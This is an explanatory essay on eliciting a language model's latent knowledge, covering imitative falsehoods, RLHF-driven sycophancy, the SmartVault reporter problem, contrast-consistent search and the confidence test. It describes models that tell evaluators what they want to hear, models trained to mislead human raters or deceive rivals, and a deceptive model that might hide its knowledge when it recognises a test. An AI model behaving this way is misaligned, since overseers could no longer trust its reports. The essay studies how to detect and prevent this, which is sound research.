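# Telling a model's own knowledge from its imitation of people, using questions people cannot answer

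## How a model can know more than it says

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting how human texts continue. In the first stage of training, pretraining, it adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict an enormous body of text well. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust it further, often using people's ratings of its answers. Both stages teach the model a lot about the world and a lot about what people say about the world. Where the two differ, the model may hold an accurate estimate of the truth internally and still give the answer a person would have given.

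Researchers call the problem of extracting a model's accurate estimate *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. It is manageable while people can check the answers, but gets hard on questions they cannot settle, which are also the ones where a very capable model would be most useful. In 2022 the researcher Collin Burns proposed using those questions to look inside the model for an estimate that stays confident where people would be unsure.

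### Why training rewards what people believe

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest just repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

A larger model can give more false answers because it is better at predicting text. Text that opens with a broken mirror quite often goes on to bad luck, and a better predictor reproduces that pattern more faithfully. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training text makes likely. They contrast it with ordinary failure to learn, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643). Human writing doesn't make that answer likely, so a larger model should make fewer such mistakes. On 817 questions written to test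 for popular misconceptions, the best model they tested was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models have since reversed that last trend, so the mirror example is now only an illustration and no longer represents the best systems fairly. People can correct a model that repeats the mirror story because they know it is a superstition and have often written so, but nobody can correct a model that repeats a mistake everybody shares.

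The wording of the question matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) includes an untested guess that the same model, asked whether broken mirrors really bring bad luck, would call this a superstition, because texts that ask the question that way tend to debunk the belief. If so, the model had the correct information all along, and the first question failed to draw it out.

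Human ratings bring in a second pressure. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a lean in the ratings passes into behaviour. Take questions in which the user lets slip a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the learned reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes. For a gentle push,

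change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r),

where the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given before this training. Put in words, agreement with false beliefs grows if the endorsing answers earn more reward on average than the correcting ones.

Raters favor agreeable answers less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers in three collections of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the other, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. One exception was in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. There the margin reached 23.4 points for users' invalid claims about morals and relationships.

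So raters' liking for flattery is probably a modest part of the problem. The larger part would remain even if raters didn't like flattery, because they can only reward what they believe is true. A careful and impartial rater who holds a false belief will still push the model towards it. In the experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. This side effect was much smaller when the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but that kind of reward requires someone, or something, that already has the right answer.

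### Two policies that fit the same data

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the obvious plan for getting honest answers from an AI and why it worried him. Suppose developers train an AI to do some job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. They train it to answer using questions that people can answer reliably, and hope it will then answer other questions honestly too. For example, if the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked why.

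Christiano called this hoped-for behaviour the intended policy, in which the model answers honestly and to the best of its ability. Under the alternative, the instrumental policy, the model predicts what answer a person would give, or more generally whatever answer will score well. The two policies give the same answers on the training questions because the developers chose only questions that people answer correctly. They differ only on questions that people would get wrong.

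Christiano was not sure that training would lead a clever enough model to honesty, although he said many machine-learning researchers expect it to, and "answer as well as you can" does look like the more natural rule. An AI that deals with people needs a good model of people for its job. The instrumental policy can reuse that model, whereas honesty requires a translation from the AI's own concepts into human language. He illustrated the argument with invented figures: a trillion bits to describe the AI's picture of the world, then 10,000 more for an honest translation, but only 1,000 more to point at "whatever the person will answer". With these figures, a learning process that favours short descriptions would pick the instrumental policy, but with others it could pick the honest one.

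### The diamond in the vault

The standard example of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and moving parts, which are far too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. One component, the *predictor*, takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

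A video can show a safe diamond even when the diamond has been stolen. The actions may have swapped it for a fake, or let a robber tamper with the camera. A person watching the video couldn't tell either case from one where the diamond is safe. But the predictor could hardly work out that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robbery unless its computation took account of the tampering. "Knowing" here means only that the information is in the computation and the prediction depends on it.

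The natural remedy is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies every point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is, such as inside the vault or in a robber's pack. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, without using the predictor's knowledge.

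| Case | Where the diamond is | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| Training: obvious theft | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| Training: labeller misses a fake | gone | in the vault | gone (counts as an error) | in the vault (counts as correct) |
| Later: tampering that people cannot detect | gone | no reliable label | gone | in the vault |

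Training lowers the loss, which here measures how often the reporter disagrees with the labels. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have a loss of zero, and adding more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which reporter training produces then depends on the learning process's "inductive bias", its tendency to favor some solutions over others, and people know rather little about that bias.

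Now suppose that the labellers make mistakes in a fraction ε of the training cases. The direct translator disagrees with those labels and has a loss of ε. A perfect human simulator makes the same mistakes as the labellers and keeps its loss of zero. So errors in the data do active harm: they reward the wrong reporter. (The errors have to be systematic. A random slip of the finger is as hard for the simulator to predict as for anyone else.)

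The tolerable rate of labelling errors depends on how quickly the honest reporter can learn. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if it needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is harmless, but if it needs a billion examples without a single mistake, the rate must be around one in a billion. They are fairly hopeful about keeping errors low enough. Trainers could penalise only answers that a person is sure are wrong, use a second AI to point out possible labelling mistakes, and recheck the few labels that most influence the result. But even with perfect labels, a reporter that imitates a person would score as well as an honest one. Better-informed labellers do not reliably solve this problem, because a reporter can imitate a better-informed person too.

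The argument shows that the labels leave the choice open. It does not show that training will produce a human simulator, or how often it would. Christiano and colleagues say they want a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible way of failing is enough to reject a method.

### Truthful and honest

In everyday speech "truthful" and "honest" are near enough the same. *Truthful AI* (2021) separates them. A system is *truthful* if the things it states are true. It is *honest* if it states only what it believes. A third word, *undeluded*, covers a system whose beliefs are true. In symbols:

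- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

A model that has accurate beliefs and reports them honestly is truthful, but a model can also be truthful without being honest. A human simulator that imitates a well-informed person will say true things about nearly everything that person understands, but its agreement with the predictor's own picture of the world is a coincidence. Conversely, a model that believed broken mirrors bring bad luck, and said so, would be honest but wrong. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as a truthful answer, so they measure separately whether answers are informative, since a model that always gave that answer would score as perfectly truthful.

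Ren and colleagues tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply to be its belief. Then they compared that reply with the model's answer in a setting that gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60), so the two properties don't always rise together. But because the method treats the neutral answer as the belief, a human simulator that consistently gave the popular answer, with or without pressure, would pass as honest.

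### Which questions people cannot answer

People call a question hard for several different reasons, and only some of them matter here.

Sometimes a person can't judge a claim that someone with more expertise could. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, which a palaeontologist could settle. This gap is useful for experiments because researchers can have the less expert person supervise a model and the expert grade the result.

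Other questions are beyond any living expert. Nobody yet knows whether there is life today in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, Jupiter's moon, though the question has a true answer. The SmartVault has a similar case, in which an attack on the camera exploits some property of transistors that no human understands. From here on, a *question beyond human competence* means one that has a true answer but that no available human judge can settle. The same question can therefore be beyond competence in one setting and not in another, depending on who is available.

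Many famously difficult problems fall outside this definition because their answers are easy to check. A proof may take years to find but only minutes for a proof-checking program to confirm, and a programmer can test code that they couldn't have written. Shapira and colleagues point out that in such cases the reward can depend directly on correctness, and that if it favours something else, the checker was badly specified. A model gets no reward for imitating human opinion on these problems.

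Some questions have no true answer, or none that observation could supply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a separate label to claims that rest on faith or values, for which an empirical check would be inappropriate. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside and keep to clear questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Anyone who wants to learn something from questions that divide or baffle people needs to separate out such cases too, because people are unsure about values as well as facts, and a model that gives a firm opinion on a matter of taste has not revealed hidden knowledge.

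### Confidence, calibration and probes

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a claim is to be true. *Confidence*, on a yes-or-no question, is how far that number is from 0.5, so 0.97 and 0.03 represent equal confidence in opposite answers. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives an 80% probability, 80% are true. A model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the claims. If half of them are true, a model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

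The confidence models state in words is not very well calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while they were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard tasks. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. One cause may be how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always gives a higher expected score.

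Some evidence suggests that models' confidence matches their accuracy more closely before post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to their own answers before and after that stage. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264. This is one reason to look at a model's internal numbers as well as its prose.

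The usual tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that used a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to tell clear truths from clear lies with 94% accuracy.

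A probe that learns from human labels runs into the same tie as the reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this in a small game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the rules require it to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In rounds with an ally, the true bit and the answer the rules require are the same, so a probe fitted to those rounds could be reading either. Jayabahu fitted one on a model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, then tested it on the rival rounds. It scored 0.006 as a detector of truth, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. A second probe, fitted to both kinds of round with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

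So the true bit could still be read, though this was an easy case because the prompt had stated it outright. The second probe succeeded because it had correctly labelled examples on which the two readings disagree. Nobody can provide such labels for questions beyond human competence, and Burns's proposal is an attempt to do without them.

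## The proposal: look for confidence where people have none

Burns's plan replaces human labels with two steps. The first searches the model's activations for quantities that behave as truth would, for instance by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. Several quantities may qualify, including the model's own estimate of whether a statement is true and its estimate of what people would say, so the second step chooses between them. Burns, Ye and colleagues built and tested the search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The second step is still only a proposal, which Burns argued for in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge…” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (December 2022).

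Burns avoids labels partly because people can't provide them for questions beyond human competence. Another reason is that researchers can experiment only on today's models but want results that will also hold for much more capable ones. A method that depends on human judgment should stop working once people can no longer judge the answers, so its success today is little evidence that it will work later. A method without labels treats questions the same way whether or not people can answer them, so success on questions people can answer is some evidence that it will work on those they can't. Burns cautions that today's models may contain only something like "what a human would say is true", and that a future model's own belief might be a different kind of thing.

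### How the search works

The method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It requires a set of yes-or-no questions and access to the model's activations, and it does not change the model.

The researchers turn each question into a contrast pair by writing it out twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and nobody has to know which. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at the last word of each as a long list of numbers, φ(x⁺) for the "yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "no" text.

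**Normalization.** The two texts differ in their truth, but also in their last word, and a search for differences could easily find the word instead. So the researchers average the activations over all the "yes" texts and subtract that average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same for the "no" texts with μ⁻:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Whatever all the "yes" texts have in common disappears, but the difference between true and false texts remains, because Burns and colleagues balanced their questions so that only about half of the "yes" texts are true.

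**The probe.** A linear probe turns each list into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's output is p⁺ on the "yes" text and p⁻ on the "no" text.

**The losses.** With labels, one would now adjust θ and b until the outputs matched them. CCS instead adjusts them to make two penalties small:

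consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But it is also zero for a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. CCS therefore adds a confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss is not enough by itself either, since a probe that called every text false would minimize it. CCS averages the sum of the two losses over all the questions. The table gives this sum for a single question for some possible outputs.

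| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The search starts from random weights and lowers the total step by step. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and checked whether the average was above 0.5.

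CCS assigns the same loss to a confident "yes" as to a confident "no", so a probe that classifies every text wrongly has as low a loss as one that classifies every text correctly. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten collections of questions, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, identifying the topic of news articles and everyday physical reasoning. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, in which they asked the model directly and took the answer it gave the higher probability. They also shifted the cut-off so that half the answers came out each way, which raises prompting's accuracy by about 5 points. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and prompting 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels reached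 83.7%, which they treated as a ceiling. These averages leave out one of the six models because it had been trained on nine of the ten collections.

The gain varied by model. On T5, CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8% for prompting, but on RoBERTa it did about 2 points worse than prompting. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across phrasings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

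The four-point improvement was small, but it was surprising that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could compete with asking the model at all. Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS was reading something other than the answer the model was about to give. They put a string of absurd questions and answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of prompting dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model kept its knowledge while its output was corrupted, because most of the other models weren't much affected by the absurd prefix, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA. The drop may be due to the strange format rather than the false answers.

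A cleaner test uses DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words. Its output is not very informative when a text has no blanks. On product reviews without blanks, reading the answer off the output gave 71.6% accuracy, and CCS gave 93.7%.

The experiments' scoring had a flaw. Because the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one, Burns and colleagues computed accuracy on the test questions with each group taken as true, then reported the higher figure. A probe that was right 30% of the time would therefore count as 70% accurate, and no probe could score below 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured how much this helps by scoring untrained probes with random weights in the same way, and they averaged 75% on some of the easy collections. Burns replied in the discussion that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors by a factor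 of five, and agreed that later work should use random probes as the comparison.

Burns and colleagues described a way to orient the probe without labels, but they didn't test it. If CCS puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false. The combined statement "both of these are true" is therefore false, so the group CCS puts it in is the group of false statements. This would work only if the model can evaluate combined statements. Using a few questions with known answers would be simpler, but the method would then need some labels.

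Later studies found more serious failures of CCS, which a later section covers. But even perfect results here would not have addressed the main problem. People can answer all these questions, so the true answer and the answer people would give are nearly always the same. Burns says in his post that the experiments do not show how to distinguish the two.

### Why a model would represent an answer nobody knows

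The post is about an imagined future model, "GPT-n", trained like today's language models but much more capable. Suppose developers train it to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it becomes very good at predicting articles that nobody has written yet. To do this, it would need a better picture of the world than any person has. Burns assumes that the model is not actively trying to hide its internal representations, and asks whether that picture would contain anything as convenient as a true-or-false value for an English sentence.

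A language model could have a lot of knowledge relevant to a sentence without ever computing whether the sentence is true. Similarly, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level, presumably has superhuman concepts, but they have no connection to language.

Burns's main argument that GPT-n would compute whether a statement is correct uses a few-shot prompt, which shows a model several solved examples before a new question. The prompt would contain several questions that GPT-n can answer but no person can, with their correct answers, followed by a new question of the same kind. The text evidently comes from a source that gets such questions right, so a good predictor should continue it with another right answer. To do that, the model has to keep track of whether the earlier answers are correct, much as it keeps track of whether a review is favourable because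 this helps it predict the next sentence. Its activations would then represent whether a statement is correct, even when no person can assess it.

Nobody has such a list of answers, but it is only a hypothetical meant to show that the model *can* represent truth on these questions. To get the model to do so in practice, Burns suggests a prompt that leads it to give some weight to the possibility that the text's author is truthful and has superhuman knowledge. The model would then gain by working out what that author would say. It wouldn't have to output the answer, because a probe only requires the model to consider whether a sentence is true, and Burns thinks this is much easier to achieve than getting the model to output the answer.

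The argument is weakest for text written by ordinary people. Knowing what such an author believes helps a model predict the next sentence, but where those beliefs differ from the truth, also knowing the truth adds little. Burns allows for this by hypothesizing that GPT-n will either represent the truth of such statements or be easy to prompt or train to do so.

### Christiano's reservation

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he mostly agreed. He accepted the few-shot argument and that the model would represent truth in some sense of the word. But he doubted how simple it would be to read out that representation, compared with reading out the rule "use what you know to give whatever answer minimizes the loss", which is close to the instrumental policy he had described in 2021. If a model understands things that people don't, he saw no clear reason why the truth of English sentences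 about those things should have a very simple form inside the model.

If a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the truth, then honesty is far simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and ordinary training on human labels, with a preference for simple probes, would probably find it too. If recovering the truth takes a complicated computation, CCS has no particular advantage. Christiano therefore thought that whether a method uses labels was not the main question. He valued methods like CCS chiefly as a check. He thought researchers should use any labels they have, but that a probe that works well only with labels has probably overfitted. Burns answered that he wasn't relying on simplicity alone. He hoped to identify enough properties of truth that only one quantity in the model could have them all.

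Christiano and Burns also read the 2022 results differently. Christiano was not surprised that a model would contain a clean feature close to the answer it is about to give, so he learned little from CCS matching zero-shot prompting. He judged CCS by how much of the gap between prompting and the ceiling it closed, which he put at about half. By the published averages, it closed 4 points of a 16.5-point gap, or about a quarter. The share rises to about 40% if the comparison is with prompting before the cut-off was adjusted, which scored 62.8%. Burns had expected that finding such a feature at all would require labels, but he agreed that the results provide little evidence about superhuman questions.

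Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler than minimizing the loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his own hypothesis, a slightly different claim, at roughly 75–80%, and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. Burns also said that most of his probability came from the clause about modifying the model. Taken literally, that leaves less than 40% for a model that represents truth in the required way without being modified.

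### From a few candidates to one

Even if a model represents the truth in a way that is simple to read, CCS could still return "what a human would say" instead. Those answers are also consistent, because a person who thinks a statement is likely thinks its negation is unlikely. Burns thought this would probably happen by default, and offered four hypotheses under which the problem could be overcome.

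1. GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. It is often useful for it to consider whether a statement is true, or whether people would think so. It is seldom useful to consider whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asks.
2. Researchers can find all of these features. They could run CCS once, run it again with the requirement that the new feature be uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
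3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature without human labels.

The first three would reduce a hard problem to a short list of candidates. Burns measures the length of the list in bits, where each bit is a yes-or-no choice that halves it. He expected one to three bits to remain, so at most eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different. He thought getting this far might be almost the whole problem. Whether the list is short is disputed, and a later section covers the evidence.

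The fourth hypothesis relies on questions beyond human competence. In the simplest case there are two candidates, what a human would say and what GPT-n believes, and the researchers need one bit of information to choose between them. On questions that only GPT-n can answer, people would have to say "I don't know", so the human candidate should be near 50/50, while the other should give a confident "true" or "false". The researchers take the confident candidate as the model's belief. This is the *confidence test*. A footnote in Burns's post credits the idea to fellow alignment researcher Beth Barnes.

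The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test. Suppose a search has found two features, A and B, that agree on every question people can check. The researchers read the probability p of "yes" from each feature on ten questions that nobody can settle, and compute |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty either way.

| Question | A: probability of yes | A: confidence | B: probability of yes | B: confidence |
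|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| **Mean** | | **0.09** | | **0.82** |

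The test selects B without anyone knowing the answer to any of the ten questions, which is the idea's appeal. For the same reason, the result doesn't depend on whether B's answers are right. If every probability p in B's column were replaced with 1 − p, each answer would flip, but the mean would still be 0.82. The researchers would need easy questions, or the trick with combined statements, to learn which end of B means "true". A feature that was confidently wrong on all ten questions would also pass as well as one that was right, so the test assumes that confidence on such questions comes from knowledge. Another later section discusses whether it does.

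### Where the confidence comes from

Two calculations, both new here and based on the published formulas, show that the confidence of a CCS probe needs careful handling.

The first concerns the search. A feature that assigns 0.5 to both halves of a contrast pair has a consistency loss of zero, but its confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25. If the researchers fit CCS directly on the ten hard questions and both features are perfectly consistent, the average loss would be about 0.21 for A and 0.02 for B, so the search would already select B over A without a separate test.

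This could help the proposal. In the discussion of Roger's results, Burns pointed out that researchers can always include superhuman questions among those used for fitting, and by this arithmetic, doing so would steer the search away from the human candidate. But it would also make a probe's confidence weaker evidence, because the loss pushes any probe towards extreme probabilities on the questions used to fit it, so its confidence is partly a product of the method. Roger saw something like this on ordinary questions. Some probes were very confident on new examples but also inconsistent, rating "yes" and "no" both likely or both unlikely. Their loss on those examples was sometimes above 0.20, which a probe could get by answering 0.4 every time. For confidence to count as evidence, researchers should measure it on hard questions not used for fitting.

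The second calculation concerns scale. A linear probe computes a score z and turns it into a probability, σ(z). Take the constant b to be zero and multiply all the weights by 20. Every score grows by a factor of 20, but none changes sign, so the probe gives the same yes-or-no answers as before. Its apparent confidence changes completely:

| Probe | Score z on a hard question | Probability of yes | Confidence |
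|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidate | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Model's belief | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Human candidate, weights × 20 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With the larger weights, the human candidate wins the confidence test, although it contains no new information. Nothing in the network favours either set of weights. Burns and colleagues point out that one can similarly stretch a direction in the activations themselves without changing the model's behaviour, as long as the later layers compensate.

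So the scale has to come from somewhere else, and easy questions are the natural source. Researchers could choose one multiplier for each probe that makes it well calibrated on questions with known answers, then keep that multiplier fixed on the hard ones. Both candidates agree with people's answers on easy questions, so the same labels would work for both, and would also show which end of each probe means "true". The averages subtracted during normalization need similar care, because if the answer to all ten hard questions were "yes", subtracting an average taken over those ten alone would remove the signal the test is meant to detect.

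These repairs use a few labels, but this is a small concession because people can supply them reliably. They also assume that a scale set on easy questions still holds on hard ones, which is harder to check. Burns and colleagues left the calibration of CCS to future work.

### When people are confidently wrong

Ansh Radhakrishnan, another researcher, objected in the comments that a human simulator can be confident even where it is wrong. People who think they have all the relevant information are often confident and mistaken, either because someone is deceiving them or because they have missed something subtle that the model has picked up. In the SmartVault example, a person who sees the diamond on the screen would say it is there rather than answer "50/50", even when the diamond is gone.

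Burns agreed that there are plenty of such cases, but replied that the researchers choose the questions for this step and can pick ones on which people know they have no real opinion. Radhakrishnan accepted this and said the strategy might "just work".

The reply involves two uses of questions. The researchers would first use questions without a popular answer to identify the right feature. They would then check that feature on the vault question, where the human candidate is confident and wrong. The confidence test doesn't have to work on the vault question, but the feature must mean the same thing there as it did on the questions used to identify it.

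Choosing the questions is also hard. Questions on which people have no opinion are easy to find, but the model won't be able to answer some of them either, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. If the model knows none of the answers, its belief should also be near 50/50 and the test should end in a harmless tie. The researchers need only enough questions that the model can answer for the average to show a difference.

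How the human candidate represents ignorance also matters. A feature for "would a person assert this?" could be low for both answers, because a person who doesn't know asserts neither. Then p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0 and the loss is 1, as in the last row of the table of losses, so CCS fitted on such questions would tend to reject the feature. The test is meant for a feature that tracks how likely a person would think the statement is to be true.

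### A third candidate

Burns also considered a model that represents "what a misaligned AI system would say", where misaligned means having aims that its developers did not intend. This case is harder because an imitation of a superhuman liar can draw on everything the model knows. It can therefore be as confident on hard questions as the model's own belief, and the confidence test can't separate the two.

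For this case Burns sketched a different test. Suppose the researchers have both features but don't know which is which. Wherever the two disagree, the misaligned one gives an answer that is false according to the model's own knowledge. Burns guesses that this kind of lying has to be deliberate, so the part of the model that simulates the liar must keep some record of when it is lying. The disagreements should then be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest feature's. The researchers could train a classifier on each set of representations, and the one that predicts the disagreements better would be the liar's.

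This sketch is much less developed than the confidence test, as Burns said himself. Both features come from the same network, and the sketch includes no way to decide which activations belong to which feature. Another commenter proposed checking more logical rules instead. For example, a feature that marks both "P" and "P implies Q" as true should also mark "Q" as true. A model's own beliefs may pass such checks more reliably than its picture of what someone else would say, since people also find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to keep up an elaborate lie.

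Both tests were meant for a model that *simulates* a misaligned system. Burns notes that such a simulation would probably not be aware of the proposal, because the model uses the feature for its own purposes, whether or not anyone is looking for it. But Radhakrishnan worried that a model that was itself deceptive might recognise when it was being tested and compute only what a human simulator would believe, leaving no second feature to find. He thought that guarding against this would take some check during training that training was selecting against the human simulator.

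## The objection from theory: dishonest reporters can be confident too

The confidence test picks out the model's belief only if the rival feature is unsure on the chosen questions. Burns gave a reason to expect this when the rival feature represents what people would say. But a reporter can be confident even when it fails to pass on what the model knows. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Christiano studied the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, described several such reporters in 2021 and 2022. They presented these reporters as objections to training methods, since Burns had not yet published his test, but most are also objections to the test.

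### Why one counterexample is enough

ARC's research method is a game for two players. A "builder" proposes a way to train a reporter. A "breaker" then describes a situation in which that training would fail, specifying how the predictor works, how people reason, and which bad reporter would have as low a loss as the honest one. The builder can reply that the description contradicts itself, or that training would still find the honest reporter. If neither reply works, the builder has to propose something else. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a training method for which they can't find a counterexample, even after trying hard.

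The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. In most of the examples, both the predictor and the people reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Someone who knows the values of a few variables can use the net to work out probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier. But a predictor could work this way, and they don't accept a method that would fail if it did.

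"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a stricter definition of failure. The model must understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. For example, a system fails if it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake will have replaced the real one, but still answers that the real diamond is in the room.

The main reason for this severity is that a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could work well for years and then fail soon after AI becomes superhuman, with little warning and no time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues also hope that the worst case is easier to work on, because they can test an idea immediately against a simple imagined case instead of waiting for experiments on messy real systems.

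### Experts lean

The most ordinary reporter that can defeat the confidence test imitates experts, who often have firm opinions about questions they can't settle.

One such question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In late November, Maier (2026) wrote in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody had proved the answer since the question arose in 1971. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded VP versus VNP as a "warmup" to P versus NP since the late 1970s.

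The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers and others about P and NP three times. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, by Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, gives the results. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought that P and NP differ, as did 126 of 152 (83%) in 2012 and 109 of 124 (88%) in 2019. In the same three polls, 9%, 8% and 12% thought they are equal. (The column prints 9% for 2012, but 12 out of 152 is 8%.) Among the people Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% said in 2019 that P and NP differ.

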